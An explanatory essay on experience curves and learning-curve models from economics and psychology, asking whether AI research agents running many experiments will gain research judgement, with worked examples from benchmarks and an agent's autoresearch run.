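# Experience curves and research judgement in automated AI research

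## The experience curve and the argument that applies it to AI research

An experience curve relates the cost of making something to the quantity the maker has already produced. In its usual form, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. A factory that needs 100 hours of labour for its first aircraft and 80 for its second will need 64 for its fourth. The usual explanation is learning by doing, which is improvement that comes from the work itself, without separate training or investment.

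AI agents now propose, run and interpret experiments in AI research, and they can run far more experiments than a person. If research skill improves with the number of experiments run, the way aircraft assembly improves with the number of aircraft built, these agents should soon be very good researchers. This inference relies heavily on the industrial experience curve, so judging it requires knowing what the curve is and how well established it is.

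### Wright's aircraft and the formula

Psychologists studied learning in individuals before anyone studied it in factories. Jovanovic (1995) dates the formal study of learning curves to 1899, when Bryan and Harter reported on operators sending and receiving Morse code. After ten months, the operators were four or five times as productive as in their first month.

The industrial experience curve came from aviation. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", which plotted cost against an aircraft's place in the production sequence. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes the result as a curve that fell steeply, then flattened, and became a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

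A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law, and Wright's law is the power law

y = a·n^(−b)

where y is the cost of the nth unit, a is the cost of the first, n is cumulative output and b is the exponent, or slope. Doubling n multiplies cost by 2^(−b) wherever on the curve the doubling happens. That number is the progress ratio, the share of cost that remains after each doubling. (Many economists use "learning rate" for the percentage saved, but the phrase has another meaning in machine learning.)

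Aircraft gave the standard example, an 80% curve. As Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explained it to managers, the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. To find b, solve 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives about 0.32. Unit 8 lies three doublings after unit 1, so it costs 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of what unit 1 cost. Small changes in the progress ratio matter a great deal over many doublings:

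| Progress ratio | Exponent b | Cost of unit 8 (unit 1 = 100) | Cost of unit 1,024 | Growth in output needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 73 | 35 | 96-fold |
| 80% | 0.32 | 51 | 11 | 8.6-fold |
| 70% | 0.51 | 34 | 3 | 3.8-fold |

The last column shows why cost seems to fall quickly at first and slowly later. On an 80% curve, the maker's unit cost halves by about the ninth unit, halves again by about unit 74, and halves a third time by about unit 640.

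Some accounts, such as Ferguson (1969) in *Learning by Doing*, give Wright's result as an exponent of one third. This is nearly the same curve, since 2^(−1/3) is 0.79. Accounts also differ on what y stands for, which matters more. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis was about the cumulative average labour cost of all aircraft so far, whereas the formula above gives the cost of the latest one. If the first aircraft takes 100 hours and the average of the first two is 80, the second took only 60. The two versions soon fall at the same rate, but they disagree noticeably over the first few units, so anyone fitting a curve to a short run of data has to say which one they mean.

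Wright did not call the relation a learning curve. In *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Thompson (2012) points out that only one of Wright's three explanations, that workers become more proficient, is unambiguously about organisational learning. The other two, spreading machine set-up time over more units and tooling that lets less skilled people do the job, may apply simply because a plant is large. Thompson counts the fall of cost with cumulative output among the best-documented regularities in economics, but still thinks the evidence is too thin to treat it as a curve of organisational learning. The Boston Consulting Group, which popularised the name "experience curve" in the 1960s, was less careful. It told its clients that costs fell by 20 to 30% with every doubling and that the decline "goes on in time without limit".

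Mishina's own case, the B-17 bomber that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War, shows how hard it is to separate learning from scale. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 each took 142,837 hours of direct labour, and by August 1944 the figure had fallen to 15,316. A standard fit gives b = 0.47, a progress ratio of 72%. But monthly output had also climbed, from five aircraft to a peak of 362. Because cumulative output is the sum of monthly output, the two rose together, and a regression can hardly distinguish their effects on hours. Boeing then wound production down, and in December 1944 each airframe took 21,357 hours, even though cumulative output was still rising. A curve that depends on n alone cannot turn upwards, so something besides accumulated experience also affected the hours.

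### Arrow's theory of growth

Economists around 1960 knew that machines and labour alone could not account for the growth of income per head, and they attributed the rest to technical progress, which they modelled as a trend over time. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, called such trends "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to act on. He instead made productivity depend on experience, which he measured by cumulative investment, reasoning that every new machine changes the conditions of work and so gives people something new to learn from. Groth (2015), in *Learning by investing*, sets out a simplified version in which the technology level is K^λ, where K is the economy's accumulated capital and λ, the learning parameter, lies between 0 and 1. Every firm benefits from what the others learn. In the long run,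 output per head grows at the rate λm/(1 − λ), where m is the growth rate of the labour force. If λ is one third, output per head grows by 0.5% a year when the labour force grows by 1% a year, and does not grow when the labour force is constant. Learning by doing raises productivity in this model, but it cannot sustain growth in output per head without a growing labour force, because each addition to experience raises productivity by less than the one before.

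Arrow chose not to measure experience by output because, as Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, he had concluded from psychological theories of learning that people learn by solving new problems and not by repeating old ones. Output would have been the more obvious measure, given examples like the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. Ferguson describes how Horndal made no new investment for fifteen years and yet raised output per worker by about 2% a year, or roughly a third over the whole period. Ballandonne (2015), in *Creating Increasing Returns*, traces the phrase "learning by doing" to the influence of the educational philosopher John Dewey, and the log-linear equation to work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied aircraft costs for the US Air Force. The equation counts all units alike, while the psychological theories imply that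 people learn little from making the thousandth unit of the same thing. The same conflict arises when the horizontal axis counts experiments, because a thousand experiments may each pose a new problem or may only try different settings on the same one.

### What research judgement is

Research judgement, which many sources call research taste, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *My research process*, an essay on how researchers acquire this skill, uses "research taste" more loosely for the intuitions that guide decisions throughout a project, especially when feedback is slow and there are many options. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure the skill in language models, separates strategic taste (the direction of research) from tactical taste (designing experiments and analysing the results).

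Suppose a team training a small language model changes the mix of its training data, and the model's score on a reasoning test rises by one point. A good programmer can run any follow-up quickly and without bugs, and a brilliant newcomer can derive the statistics of the test from first principles, but neither ability is enough to decide what to do next. Someone with judgement in this field may remember that runs differing only in their random seed often score a point apart on this test, and repeat the old run with a new seed before spending a month's computing budget on the new mix. If the gain holds up, they may still decide that the test is a poor guide to anything the team cares about, and drop the question. General intelligence helps with these decisions, but much of this judgement comes from knowing how similar experiments tend to turn out.

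*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this distinction. The AI model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the code and reports the results. Better programming therefore cannot raise a model's score. The benchmark defines a researcher as having twice an expert's taste if they reach the expert's score with half the serial experimental compute. On eight AI research tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, showed 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempt, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

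The benchmark supplies the problem, however, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to testing this in *TASTE*. They showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals, asked which was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model they report, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and they estimate that a human researcher would reach 77%. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than being right, since the experts may be wrong about which proposal would have turned out better. Even so, the two results together suggest that a model may be better than experts at one part of judgement, designing experiments, while still being mediocre at another, telling which projects deserve them.

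Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar split in the company's own work. Claude Mythos Preview, given code that trains a small model and told to make it faster, sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and the measure of success were fixed in advance. Anthropic reports that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

### The argument in four premises

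Judgement rises with experience where cost falls, so the sign of the exponent changes. If J is judgement and n the number of experiments behind it, the curve becomes J = J₁·n^b, where J₁ is judgement after the first experiment. Sherburn's measure makes the link to Wright almost literal: J doubles when the compute needed for a given research result halves. An automated researcher, meaning an AI agent that does research with little human help, can then climb this curve much faster than a person, provided that four things are true:

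1. Researchers learn judgement from experiments.
2. Judgement rises as a stable power of the number of experiments.
3. Past experiments keep their value.
4. An experiment run in parallel with others teaches as much as one run in sequence.

It follows that automated researchers, who can run far more experiments than any person, will soon have far better judgement.

Invented numbers illustrate how large an advantage the argument implies. A person who runs two experiments a week for twenty years has run about 2,000. A thousand copies of one AI model (instances running independently) that each run twenty experiments a week have run about a million after one year, or 500 times as many. If the copies shared what they learned and judgement followed the 80% aircraft curve, with b at 0.32, they would have about 7.4 times her judgement. With b at 0.15, they would have 2.6 times. If each copy learned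 only from its own experiments, it would have about 1,000 to learn from, half as many as she has.

Judgement may not come from running experiments. *My research process* says that people can learn taste, but only slowly, because feedback on the larger choices is slow. Someone may finish several hundred experiments before finding out whether the project was worth starting, and that gives them only one lesson in choosing projects. An AI model may also learn judgement by training on what human researchers have written, without running any experiments itself. Sherburn finds that the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is a trend across successive models by date, so it does not measure how much any of them learned from running experiments.

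The power law is also doubtful for reasons that don't depend on its mechanism. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give reverse causality and omitted variables as reasons not to read even the industrial curve as cause and effect. A product that becomes cheaper for some other reason will sell more, so the fall in cost raises cumulative output. The same could happen in research, where a laboratory with good judgement attracts more computing power and so runs more experiments. Wright's longer series also covered only about seven doublings, and the copies in the invented example above would have to extend the human curve by nine. Research may not progress smoothly enough for that. Solow (1997), in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, revised Arrow's theory by adding discrete innovations, which are what researchers seek, as a process separate from continuous improvement.

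Experience can also lose its value over time. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a commercial airliner, and found that a model in which experience depreciates fit the data, while the simple learning hypothesis did not. Only part of the experience carried over from one generation of the aircraft to the next. AI research changes its models and methods faster than Lockheed changed its airliners. If research judgement also depreciates as a field moves on, an old experiment adds less to it than a new one, and n should be effective experience (past experiments weighted by how much they taught and how far they still apply) instead of a plain count.

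The case of the thousand copies depends mostly on the assumption about parallel experiments, because nearly all of the copies' advantage comes from working at once. A researcher who runs ten experiments in sequence can use what she learns from each to design the next. If she starts all ten together, she designs the last with no more knowledge than the first, and several may test the same thing. Copies of one model are especially likely to propose the same experiments. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that, as of March 2026, AI agents produce improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to about a week of a professional's work, and adds that running an agent twice does not yield two weeks' worth. That estimate covers what agents produce. What they learn along the way could add up differently, and possibly worse, since a copy gains nothing from another copy's result until someone passes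 it on.

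## Why performance might follow a power of experience

Several mechanisms produce a curve like Wright's, some without anyone becoming more skilled. The argument about automated researchers concerns judgement, so it depends on a mechanism that involves learning. It fails if experience only improves the best result found so far.

### Random search

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained the industrial curve as the result of random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts that Muth pictured shop-floor staff learning through experience and trying new techniques at random, but the mathematics depends only on the random trials.

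Suppose a laboratory wants a cheap way to train a model to a given score. It picks training configurations at random, runs each one and keeps the cheapest. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and a random configuration costs less than c with probability c^k. If k = 1, all costs are equally likely. If k = 3, low costs are much rarer, with one configuration in eight costing less than 0.5 and one in a thousand costing less than 0.1.

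A single configuration costs more than c with probability 1 − c^k, so all n of them cost more than c with probability (1 − c^k)^n. That is also the probability that the cheapest of the n costs more than c. Adding up this probability over all values of c gives the expected cost of the cheapest:

E[best of n] = ∫₀¹ (1 − c^k)^n dc ≈ Γ(1 + 1/k) · n^(−1/k)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(1 + 1/k) is a constant close to 1. The approximation holds for large n. The power appears because (1 − c^k)^n is close to e^(−n·c^k), which drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around n·c^k = 1, where c = n^(−1/k). This is Wright's formula with b = 1/k. For k = 3, the progress ratio is 2^(−1/3), or 79%, almost exactly that of the aircraft curve.

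McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a more intuitive account of the case k = 1. Each successful draw halves the cost on average, so cost falls exponentially with the number of successes. But a draw succeeds only if it is below the current cost, and the chance of that equals the current cost. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost falls as a power of the number of attempts.

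The model also reproduces some of the curve's irregularities. With k = 3, the expected best cost is 0.75 after one draw, 0.64 after two, 0.53 after four and 0.43 after eight. The first doubling of draws reduces expected cost to 86% of its previous value, the second to 83% and the third to 81%, so improvement starts more slowly than the eventual power law implies. Muth noted the same slow start in industrial data. Progress is also uneven because new records become rarer. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n, and about seven of the first thousand draws do so. If there is a minimum possible cost, only the gap above it follows the power law, and total cost eventually levels off.

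The match with Wright's 80% is weaker evidence than it looks, because k can be chosen to fit any slope, and nobody measured k for aircraft before fitting the curve.

Researchers can estimate something similar in machine learning. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) studies random search over hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before training. Near the best settings, a few quantities determine how the best score improves with more trials. They include the best achievable loss (the model's error) and the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the settings still matter. In language-model pretraining, fine-tuning and image classification, this simple pattern held after only one or two iterations of the search. Muth's k can be calculated from the effective dimension. If the loss rises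 with the square of the distance from the best settings and six directions matter, then to halve the excess loss, a configuration must land in a region smaller by a factor of √2 in each direction, or eight times smaller overall. This corresponds to k = 3, so blind search over these settings would produce a curve very close to Wright's.

### Search and learning

The laboratory in the example has learned nothing about choosing configurations. Its thousandth choice comes from the same distribution as its first and has the same expected cost, 0.75. Yet the best configuration it has found by then costs about 0.09, and a plot of best cost against experiments run shows a steady 79% curve. A falling curve is therefore not, by itself, evidence of growing judgement, because search improves the best result without the improvement in new proposals that learning brings.

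In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) draw a related distinction between applied research, which searches a given distribution of possibilities, and basic research, which shifts that distribution. If a society keeps its effort on both constant, the pace of technological change depends on how fast basic knowledge advances. The amount of applied research determines only how far the technology in use lags behind that knowledge. Muth's model has no equivalent of basic research, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* criticizes it and its successors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

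A small extension of Muth's model shows what judgement would add. Say that a researcher has judgement J if one of her experiments is worth J random draws, because she rules out most of the bad ideas before running anything. This is close to Sherburn's measure of taste, with experiments in place of compute. A researcher whose J is always 10 gets a lower curve with the same slope. With k = 3, her best cost is 54% below the random searcher's at every n once n is large. If instead her judgement grows with experience as J = n^b, her first n experiments are worth about n^(1+b)/(1 + b) random draws, and her best cost falls as

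n^(−(1+b)/k)

Learning makes the curve steeper. With k = 3 and b = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 and the progress ratio is 71%. But a random searcher facing an easier problem, with k = 2, has the same exponent. The slope of a results curve depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the growth of judgement, and someone who sees only the results cannot separate the two.

Random search also gains nothing from waiting for results, because earlier results don't affect later draws. A thousand copies of a model that each draw one configuration at the same time do as well, on average, as one copy that draws a thousand in turn. So the assumption that parallel experiments are as good as serial ones holds exactly for random search.

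### Designs whose parts depend on one another

Muth treated a technology as one thing that the searcher replaces whole. McNerney and colleagues gave it parts. They simplified a model by Auerswald and colleagues, whose simulations had produced apparent power laws under some conditions, until they could derive the exponent. Each part has a cost, and changing it also changes the costs of d − 1 other parts. At every attempt the searcher picks a part at random, draws new costs for it and for the parts that depend on it, and keeps the new set only if its total is lower than the old one. Cost then falls as

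n^(−1/(kd))

where n is the number of attempts and k has the same meaning as before, now for a single part. The reason is the one that made k matter in Muth's model. With k = 1, the chance that d new costs add up to less than the current total C is proportional to C^d, so each halving of C makes the next success 2^d times rarer. The progress ratio is 50% for d = 1, 79% for d = 3 and 93% for d = 10. The total number of parts has no effect on the eventual slope, although a design with more parts takes longer to reach it.

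In most real designs, parts differ in how many others they affect. A part can improve when the searcher picks it or another part that affects it, so its pace of improvement depends on the smallest cluster of linked parts through which it can change. The part whose smallest cluster is largest is the bottleneck and sets the slope for the whole technology. In simulations of seven-part designs, costs fell steadily when four parts shared the slowest rate, but when a single part was slowest, costs stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply.

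A pipeline for training a language model looks tightly coupled in this sense. A new tokeniser, which cuts text into the units the model reads, changes the length of every training sequence, and so changes how much text fits in a batch, how much memory each step needs and possibly which learning rate works best. With k = 1, a laboratory that had to reset five things at every change would have a progress ratio of 87% and would need 32 times as many attempts to halve its costs. If its engineers could separate the parts so that each change affected only two of them, it would need only four times as many attempts. By this account, the research field with the most experiments will not necessarily have the steepest curve.

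The model fits research imperfectly. It assumes that the costs of the parts add up to the cost of the whole, but there is no obvious reason why the loss of a trained model should add up in this way. It also assumes that the pattern of dependence between parts never changes. The model is also hard to test. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect which with the historical slopes of different technologies. However, they know of no easy way to measure k independently, and k also affects the slope. It reflects both how hard the problem is and how effective inventors are at finding improvements. If judgement affects k, a good laboratory could have a steeper curve than a poor one for as long as both exist, even if neither learns to choose better.

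McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their searcher ignores everything tried before, and that "an intelligent designer should be able to do better". A designer could, for example, learn which parts depend on each other. A researcher who has found that the tokeniser hardly affects most other settings can stop resetting them when she changes it, and so faces a smaller d than a newcomer. Her results would improve faster than under a fixed power law, and the line on logarithmic axes would bend downwards for as long as she kept finding parts she could safely leave alone.

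### Learning to use one technology

Skill does grow in the model that Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, proposed. A worker repeatedly makes a decision z and would do best to match a target y, which she sees only afterwards. Her efficiency is

q = A[1 − (y − z)²]

where A is the most that the technology can yield. In a laboratory, z might be the learning rate for the next training run and y the rate that would have been ideal for it. The target varies from run to run, with variance v, around an average that she does not know. Her initial uncertainty about that average has variance u. She does best by setting z to her current estimate of it. After n runs, Bayes' rule reduces the variance of her uncertainty to

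x = uv/(v + nu)

and her expected efficiency is A(1 − x − v).

If A = 1, u = 0.4 and v = 0.1, her expected efficiency is 0.50 before she has any experience, 0.82 after one run, 0.89 after ten and just under 0.90 after a hundred. It can never exceed 0.90, because she cannot foresee the variation between runs. Her distance from that ceiling shrinks as a power of experience, roughly as 1/n, but her efficiency does not keep rising by a fixed percentage each time her experience doubles. Even unlimited experience would raise her expected efficiency only by a factor of 1.8, and most of that gain comes from the first run.

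Real learning is often slower, so Jovanovic and Nyarko let an activity consist of several tasks and multiplied their efficiencies together, which means a serious mistake in one task spoils the whole activity. With many tasks, the learning curve can be S-shaped. Learning is slow at first because improvement in one task helps little while the others are still going badly. Research is plausibly like this, since a well-designed experiment on a pointless question is worth little, and so is a careless analysis of a good question.

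They fitted the model to twelve learning curves. Insurance agents became 111 times as productive over three years, and half of the total gain took about a year. Productivity at a steel plant rose 2.9-fold, and half of that gain took eight months. Workers in munitions factories and at Western Electric had little left to learn after a few weeks. The case most like research judgement is coronary angioplasty, an operation to widen narrowed arteries, which doctors at 105 centres were performing for the first time. Their success rate started at about 50% and was still improving after hundreds of operations. The simple model explained only 31% of the variation in this curve, while a version that combined an easy skill with a complex one made up of fifty tasks explained 96%.

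These fits show that a bounded curve is compatible with a wide range of data, but they are weaker evidence that the mechanism is right. The fitted curves tended to rise too fast at first, and very similar curves sometimes produced quite different estimates of the number of tasks. For Western Electric, the model rated one plant's jobs as the most complex, but the company's engineers had named another plant's.

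In the model, the worker also learns the same amount from every run, whatever she decides. This leaves out the part of research that matters most here, which is that the choice of experiment determines what there is to learn from it. Better judgement could make later experiments more instructive, so judgement might grow faster than the model allows. The ceiling would still be there as long as there was a best way of using the technology and some variation that nobody could predict.

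*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a learner who can switch to a better technology, and who must keep switching for her productivity to grow in the long run. But only part of her knowledge of the old technology applies to the new one, and the larger the leap, the more expertise she loses. Suppose the fully trained worker above switches to a technology that is 20% better (A = 1.2), and her old knowledge leaves her with an uncertainty of 0.3 about the new target. Her expected efficiency falls from 0.90 to 0.72 before it climbs towards a new ceiling of 1.08. Expecting such a drop can stop a learner from ever switching.

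For a researcher who has spent years tuning one kind of model, a new architecture or training method would be a switch of this sort. Her judgement would improve, level off, get worse when the methods changed, and then improve again. Over decades it might still improve overall, but how fast would depend on how often better methods arrived and how much of her old knowledge carried over. Running more experiments with the old method would do little to speed it up.

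### Practice and the averaging problem

Psychologists have their own version of Wright's law. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, state the power law of practice as

T = B·n^(−a)

where T is the time someone takes over a task and n is the number of times they have done it. They held that it applied across the full range of human tasks, and took this as a sign that one mechanism lay behind all of them.

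Rosenbloom and Newell proposed chunking as the mechanism. People store patterns they have met as single units called chunks, and handle a chunk faster than its separate pieces. They form chunks at a constant average rate, but large patterns recur less often than small ones, so large chunks help only occasionally and progress slows down. Rosenbloom and Newell tested this on a task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which the subject presses the buttons under whichever lights are on. There are 1,023 possible patterns, so a given arrangement of all ten lights turns up about once in a thousand trials, while any given pair of neighbouring lights is often on. In an earlier experiment by Seibel, response times had followed a power law for more than 75,000 trials. Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation did so for 72,633. They had to slow it down by letting it form a chunk at only 1% of its opportunities,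 because it would otherwise have learned the entire task within about four passes through the patterns.

Some research judgement is probably pattern recognition. A researcher soon learns how too high a learning rate affects a training run because she sees it often, while she may see a particular combination of data problem and hardware fault only once in her career. However, the power law of practice describes how quickly people do a task they already know how to do correctly, and a researcher's judgement does not improve if she only reaches the same wrong conclusions faster.

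The law may not even describe individual practice. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how the evidence for it weakened. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom averaged participants' results within each of 15 data sets, and a power function fitted all 15 averaged sets better than an exponential. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves separately for each person and condition in 17 data sets, and the exponential fitted better in most cases.

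On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same share of the improvement that is still possible. On a power curve that share shrinks as practice continues. Averaging can turn the first into the second when people learn at different speeds, because everyone contributes to the early improvement and only the slow learners contribute to the later part. In one special case the result is exact. Suppose a learner's remaining room for improvement after n trials is e^(−rn), and the learning rate r varies from person to person with density e^(−r). The average over everyone is then

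∫₀^∞ e^(−r) · e^(−rn) dr = 1/(1 + n)

which is a power law for large n, although no individual follows one. A population with more slow learners has a flatter average, and a suitable mixture gives Wright's 80%.

Evans and colleagues also considered whether the exponential had done better only because it was more flexible. They reanalysed the same data and one more data set, using methods that penalise flexibility and pool information across people without averaging their data. A delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the experimental paradigms. In this function, learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

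The same effect appears when language models make repeated attempts at a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the negative logarithm of the success rate averaged over all the problems follows a power law in n if and only if the set contains enough very hard problems, distributed in the right way near p = 0. Because the model does not change between attempts, a benchmark can show a smooth power law in the number of attempts without any learning, even though no single problem follows that law.

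Averaging is harmless when the goal is to predict the average of a similar group, but the argument about automated researchers extends a single learner's curve far beyond the range anyone has observed. Suppose 100 experiments have taken a researcher halfway from her initial judgement to the best she could reach. On an exponential curve, she is 99.9% of the way there after 1,000 experiments, and the next million improve her judgement very little. If the remaining gap instead shrinks as a power of 1 + n, where n is the number of experiments, she is 65% of the way there after 1,000 and 87% after a million. Copies of one AI model differ from each other less than people do, so averaging over copies is less likely to produce a power law than averaging over people.

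A single learner could still follow something close to a power law if judgement is made up of several skills that develop at different speeds. In *Human learning*, Karl Newell (not Allen Newell), Mayer-Kress and Liu weigh the power law against a sum of exponential curves of this kind. A researcher might take weeks to learn to spot a broken training run and decades to learn to choose a good project. Her overall progress would look like a power law while some slow skill was still improving, and would level off once the slowest reached its limit.

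Of these explanations, only the power law of practice implies that judgement grows without limit, as in J = J₁·n^b. The evidence for this law is mostly averaged response times. In the table, n is the number of experiments.

| Explanation | What experience improves | Prediction for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Random search (Muth) | The best result so far, whose cost falls as n^(−1/k) | Constant |
| Interdependent parts (McNerney and colleagues) | The best design so far, whose cost falls as n^(−1/(kd)) | Constant, unless the researcher learns which parts interact |
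| Bayesian learning (Jovanovic and Nyarko) | Knowledge of the best decision | Rises to a ceiling, then drops when the technology changes |
| Power law of practice (Rosenbloom and Newell) | Speed at a familiar task | Rises as n^a without limit, if judgement behaves like speed |
| Delayed exponential (Evans and colleagues) | Speed at a familiar task | Rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, if judgement behaves like speed |

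## Telling better judgement from better results

Plotting research judgement against experience requires a measure of judgement. Most studies of research agents plot the best result so far, which is easy to log but improves with random search as well as with judgement. A closer measure is the experimental compute a researcher needs to reach a given result, since better choices of experiment waste less compute. Another is how accurately the researcher predicts the results of experiments before they run. The choice of measure matters because the same research can show fast progress on one and slow progress on another.

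### One agent's loss curve

In 2026 SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for running jobs on cloud computers, gave the coding agent Claude Code 16 GPUs and about eight hours to work on autoresearch. In this project, designed by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's loss on unseen text falls. Claude Code submitted about 910 experiments, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and about 700 gave valid results.

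The loss started at 1.003. The first 200 or so experiments, mostly sweeps of ordinary settings such as batch size and weight decay, lowered it to 0.981. The agent then tried six model widths at once and found that a wider model did better, and the loss had fallen to 0.977 by about experiment 420. Tuning the wider model lowered it to 0.975 by about experiment 560, and adjusting the optimiser lowered it to 0.974 by about experiment 700. SkyPilot reports that the remaining 210 experiments lowered it by less than 0.0001.

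Fitting Wright's formula to the four losses from experiment 200 onwards gives b = 0.006, which means that each doubling of experiments lowers the loss by 0.4%. By that measure the agent hardly improved. But the loss could never have come close to zero, because text is not perfectly predictable. If y is instead the gain over the starting loss (0.022, 0.026, 0.028 and 0.029), the exponent is 0.22 and each doubling adds 17% to the gain. A third choice is the distance from the lowest loss that five minutes of training could achieve. Nobody knows that floor, and the exponent depends heavily on the guess:

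| Quantity fitted | Exponent | Effect of doubling the experiments | Implied loss after 7,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.006 | Falls by 0.4% | 0.961 |
| Gain over the starting loss | 0.22 | Rises by 17% | 0.954 |
| Distance from a floor of 0.95 | 0.21 | Falls by 13% | 0.965 |
| Distance from a floor of 0.97 | 0.80 | Falls by 42% | 0.971 |

The quality of the fit doesn't help us choose between them, because the loss and the gain both follow a power law almost perfectly over these four points (R² = 0.997 for each), even though one exponent is nearly forty times the other. All four curves also fail the only available test, because they predict that the loss would fall by a further 0.0008 to 0.0018 between experiments 700 and 910, and it barely changed.

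Some of the later improvement may have come from faster hardware rather than research. Three of the 16 GPUs were H200s and the rest were H100s. H200s are faster, so they fit more training into five minutes, and identical configurations scored about 0.005 lower on them. The total improvement from experiment 200 to experiment 700 was 0.007, and the agent measured the 0.975 on an H200.

Claude Code noticed the difference between the GPUs without being told. It began to screen ideas on the H100s and confirm the best few on the H200s, where the ranking sometimes changed. A careful human researcher might have done the same, and this method is better evidence of judgement than anything in the loss curve, which doesn't show it.

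SkyPilot also reports that the parallel agent reached its best loss in 8 hours, nine times faster than the 72 hours a sequential agent would have taken. The sequential agent was simulated. Sixteen GPUs completed about 90 experiments an hour and a single GPU would complete about 10, so the speed-up is the ratio of the two rates, which assumes that a sequential agent would need the same number of experiments. It might need fewer, because it could use each result before choosing the next experiment, or more, if SkyPilot is right that an agent with one GPU gets stuck making small changes one at a time. In a real sequential run, reported by Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Karpathy's agent reached a loss of about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials on one GPU. SkyPilot's agent passed that level somewhere between its 200th and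 420th experiment. The comparison is rough, because differences in hardware and starting code could explain part of the gap, but it does not support the assumption that both kinds of agent need the same number of experiments.

### How far search gets without judgement

Random search produces a power law without any learning, so the shape of SkyPilot's curve isn't evidence that the agent's judgement improved. The level it reached could still be evidence of good judgement if simpler methods did much worse. Ferreira and colleagues compared several methods on the autoresearch task, giving each 24 hours of training time, with three repeats. All started from a loss of about 0.991. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the code reached 0.977. Random search reached 0.987, so it achieved only about a quarter of the agent's improvement.

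However, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a standard statistical method that samples more often from regions where earlier trials went well, also reached 0.977. It learns only where the good settings lie in one particular search, and carries nothing over to the next problem. Ferreira and colleagues did set the ranges of its 14 settings by hand. Even so, an agent's final loss on this task cannot show that it has research judgement if a method with no knowledge of language models does equally well.

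Ferreira and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating judgement, by keeping the search method fixed and changing the language model that could override its proposals. The search method, another statistical optimiser called CMA-ES, reached 0.9785 by itself. When a language model could override its proposals on 30% of trials, the result was 0.9766 with a very small model and 0.9739 with Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the difference between the two models may come from how often they could override the optimiser rather than how good their overrides were, because the small model reached 0.9744 when it could do so on only 10% of trials.

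The slope of a results curve can be even more misleading than its level. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two language-model agents ran on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Li fitted a power law to the gap between the best score so far and an estimated ceiling. The exponent was 0.11 for the agents' 3,003 experiments after the last bug fix, and 0.77 for a separate random search of 172 configurations. Random search had a much steeper curve because it was quickly approaching a lower ceiling. After 50 experiments, its best score was 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents.

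Li also shuffled the order of the agents' experiments, which removes any trace of learning from one experiment to the next. The best-so-far curves still fitted a power law well, with an average R² of 0.81, and about one shuffle in twenty fitted as well as the real order did. A curve that never falls and rises less and less often will usually look something like a power law. A data leak contaminated 8,730 of the evaluations, and the best score Li reports for the whole campaign (0.9245) is lower than the scores in the slope analysis. These problems make the campaign weak evidence about how well agents do research, but they don't affect the point about shuffling.

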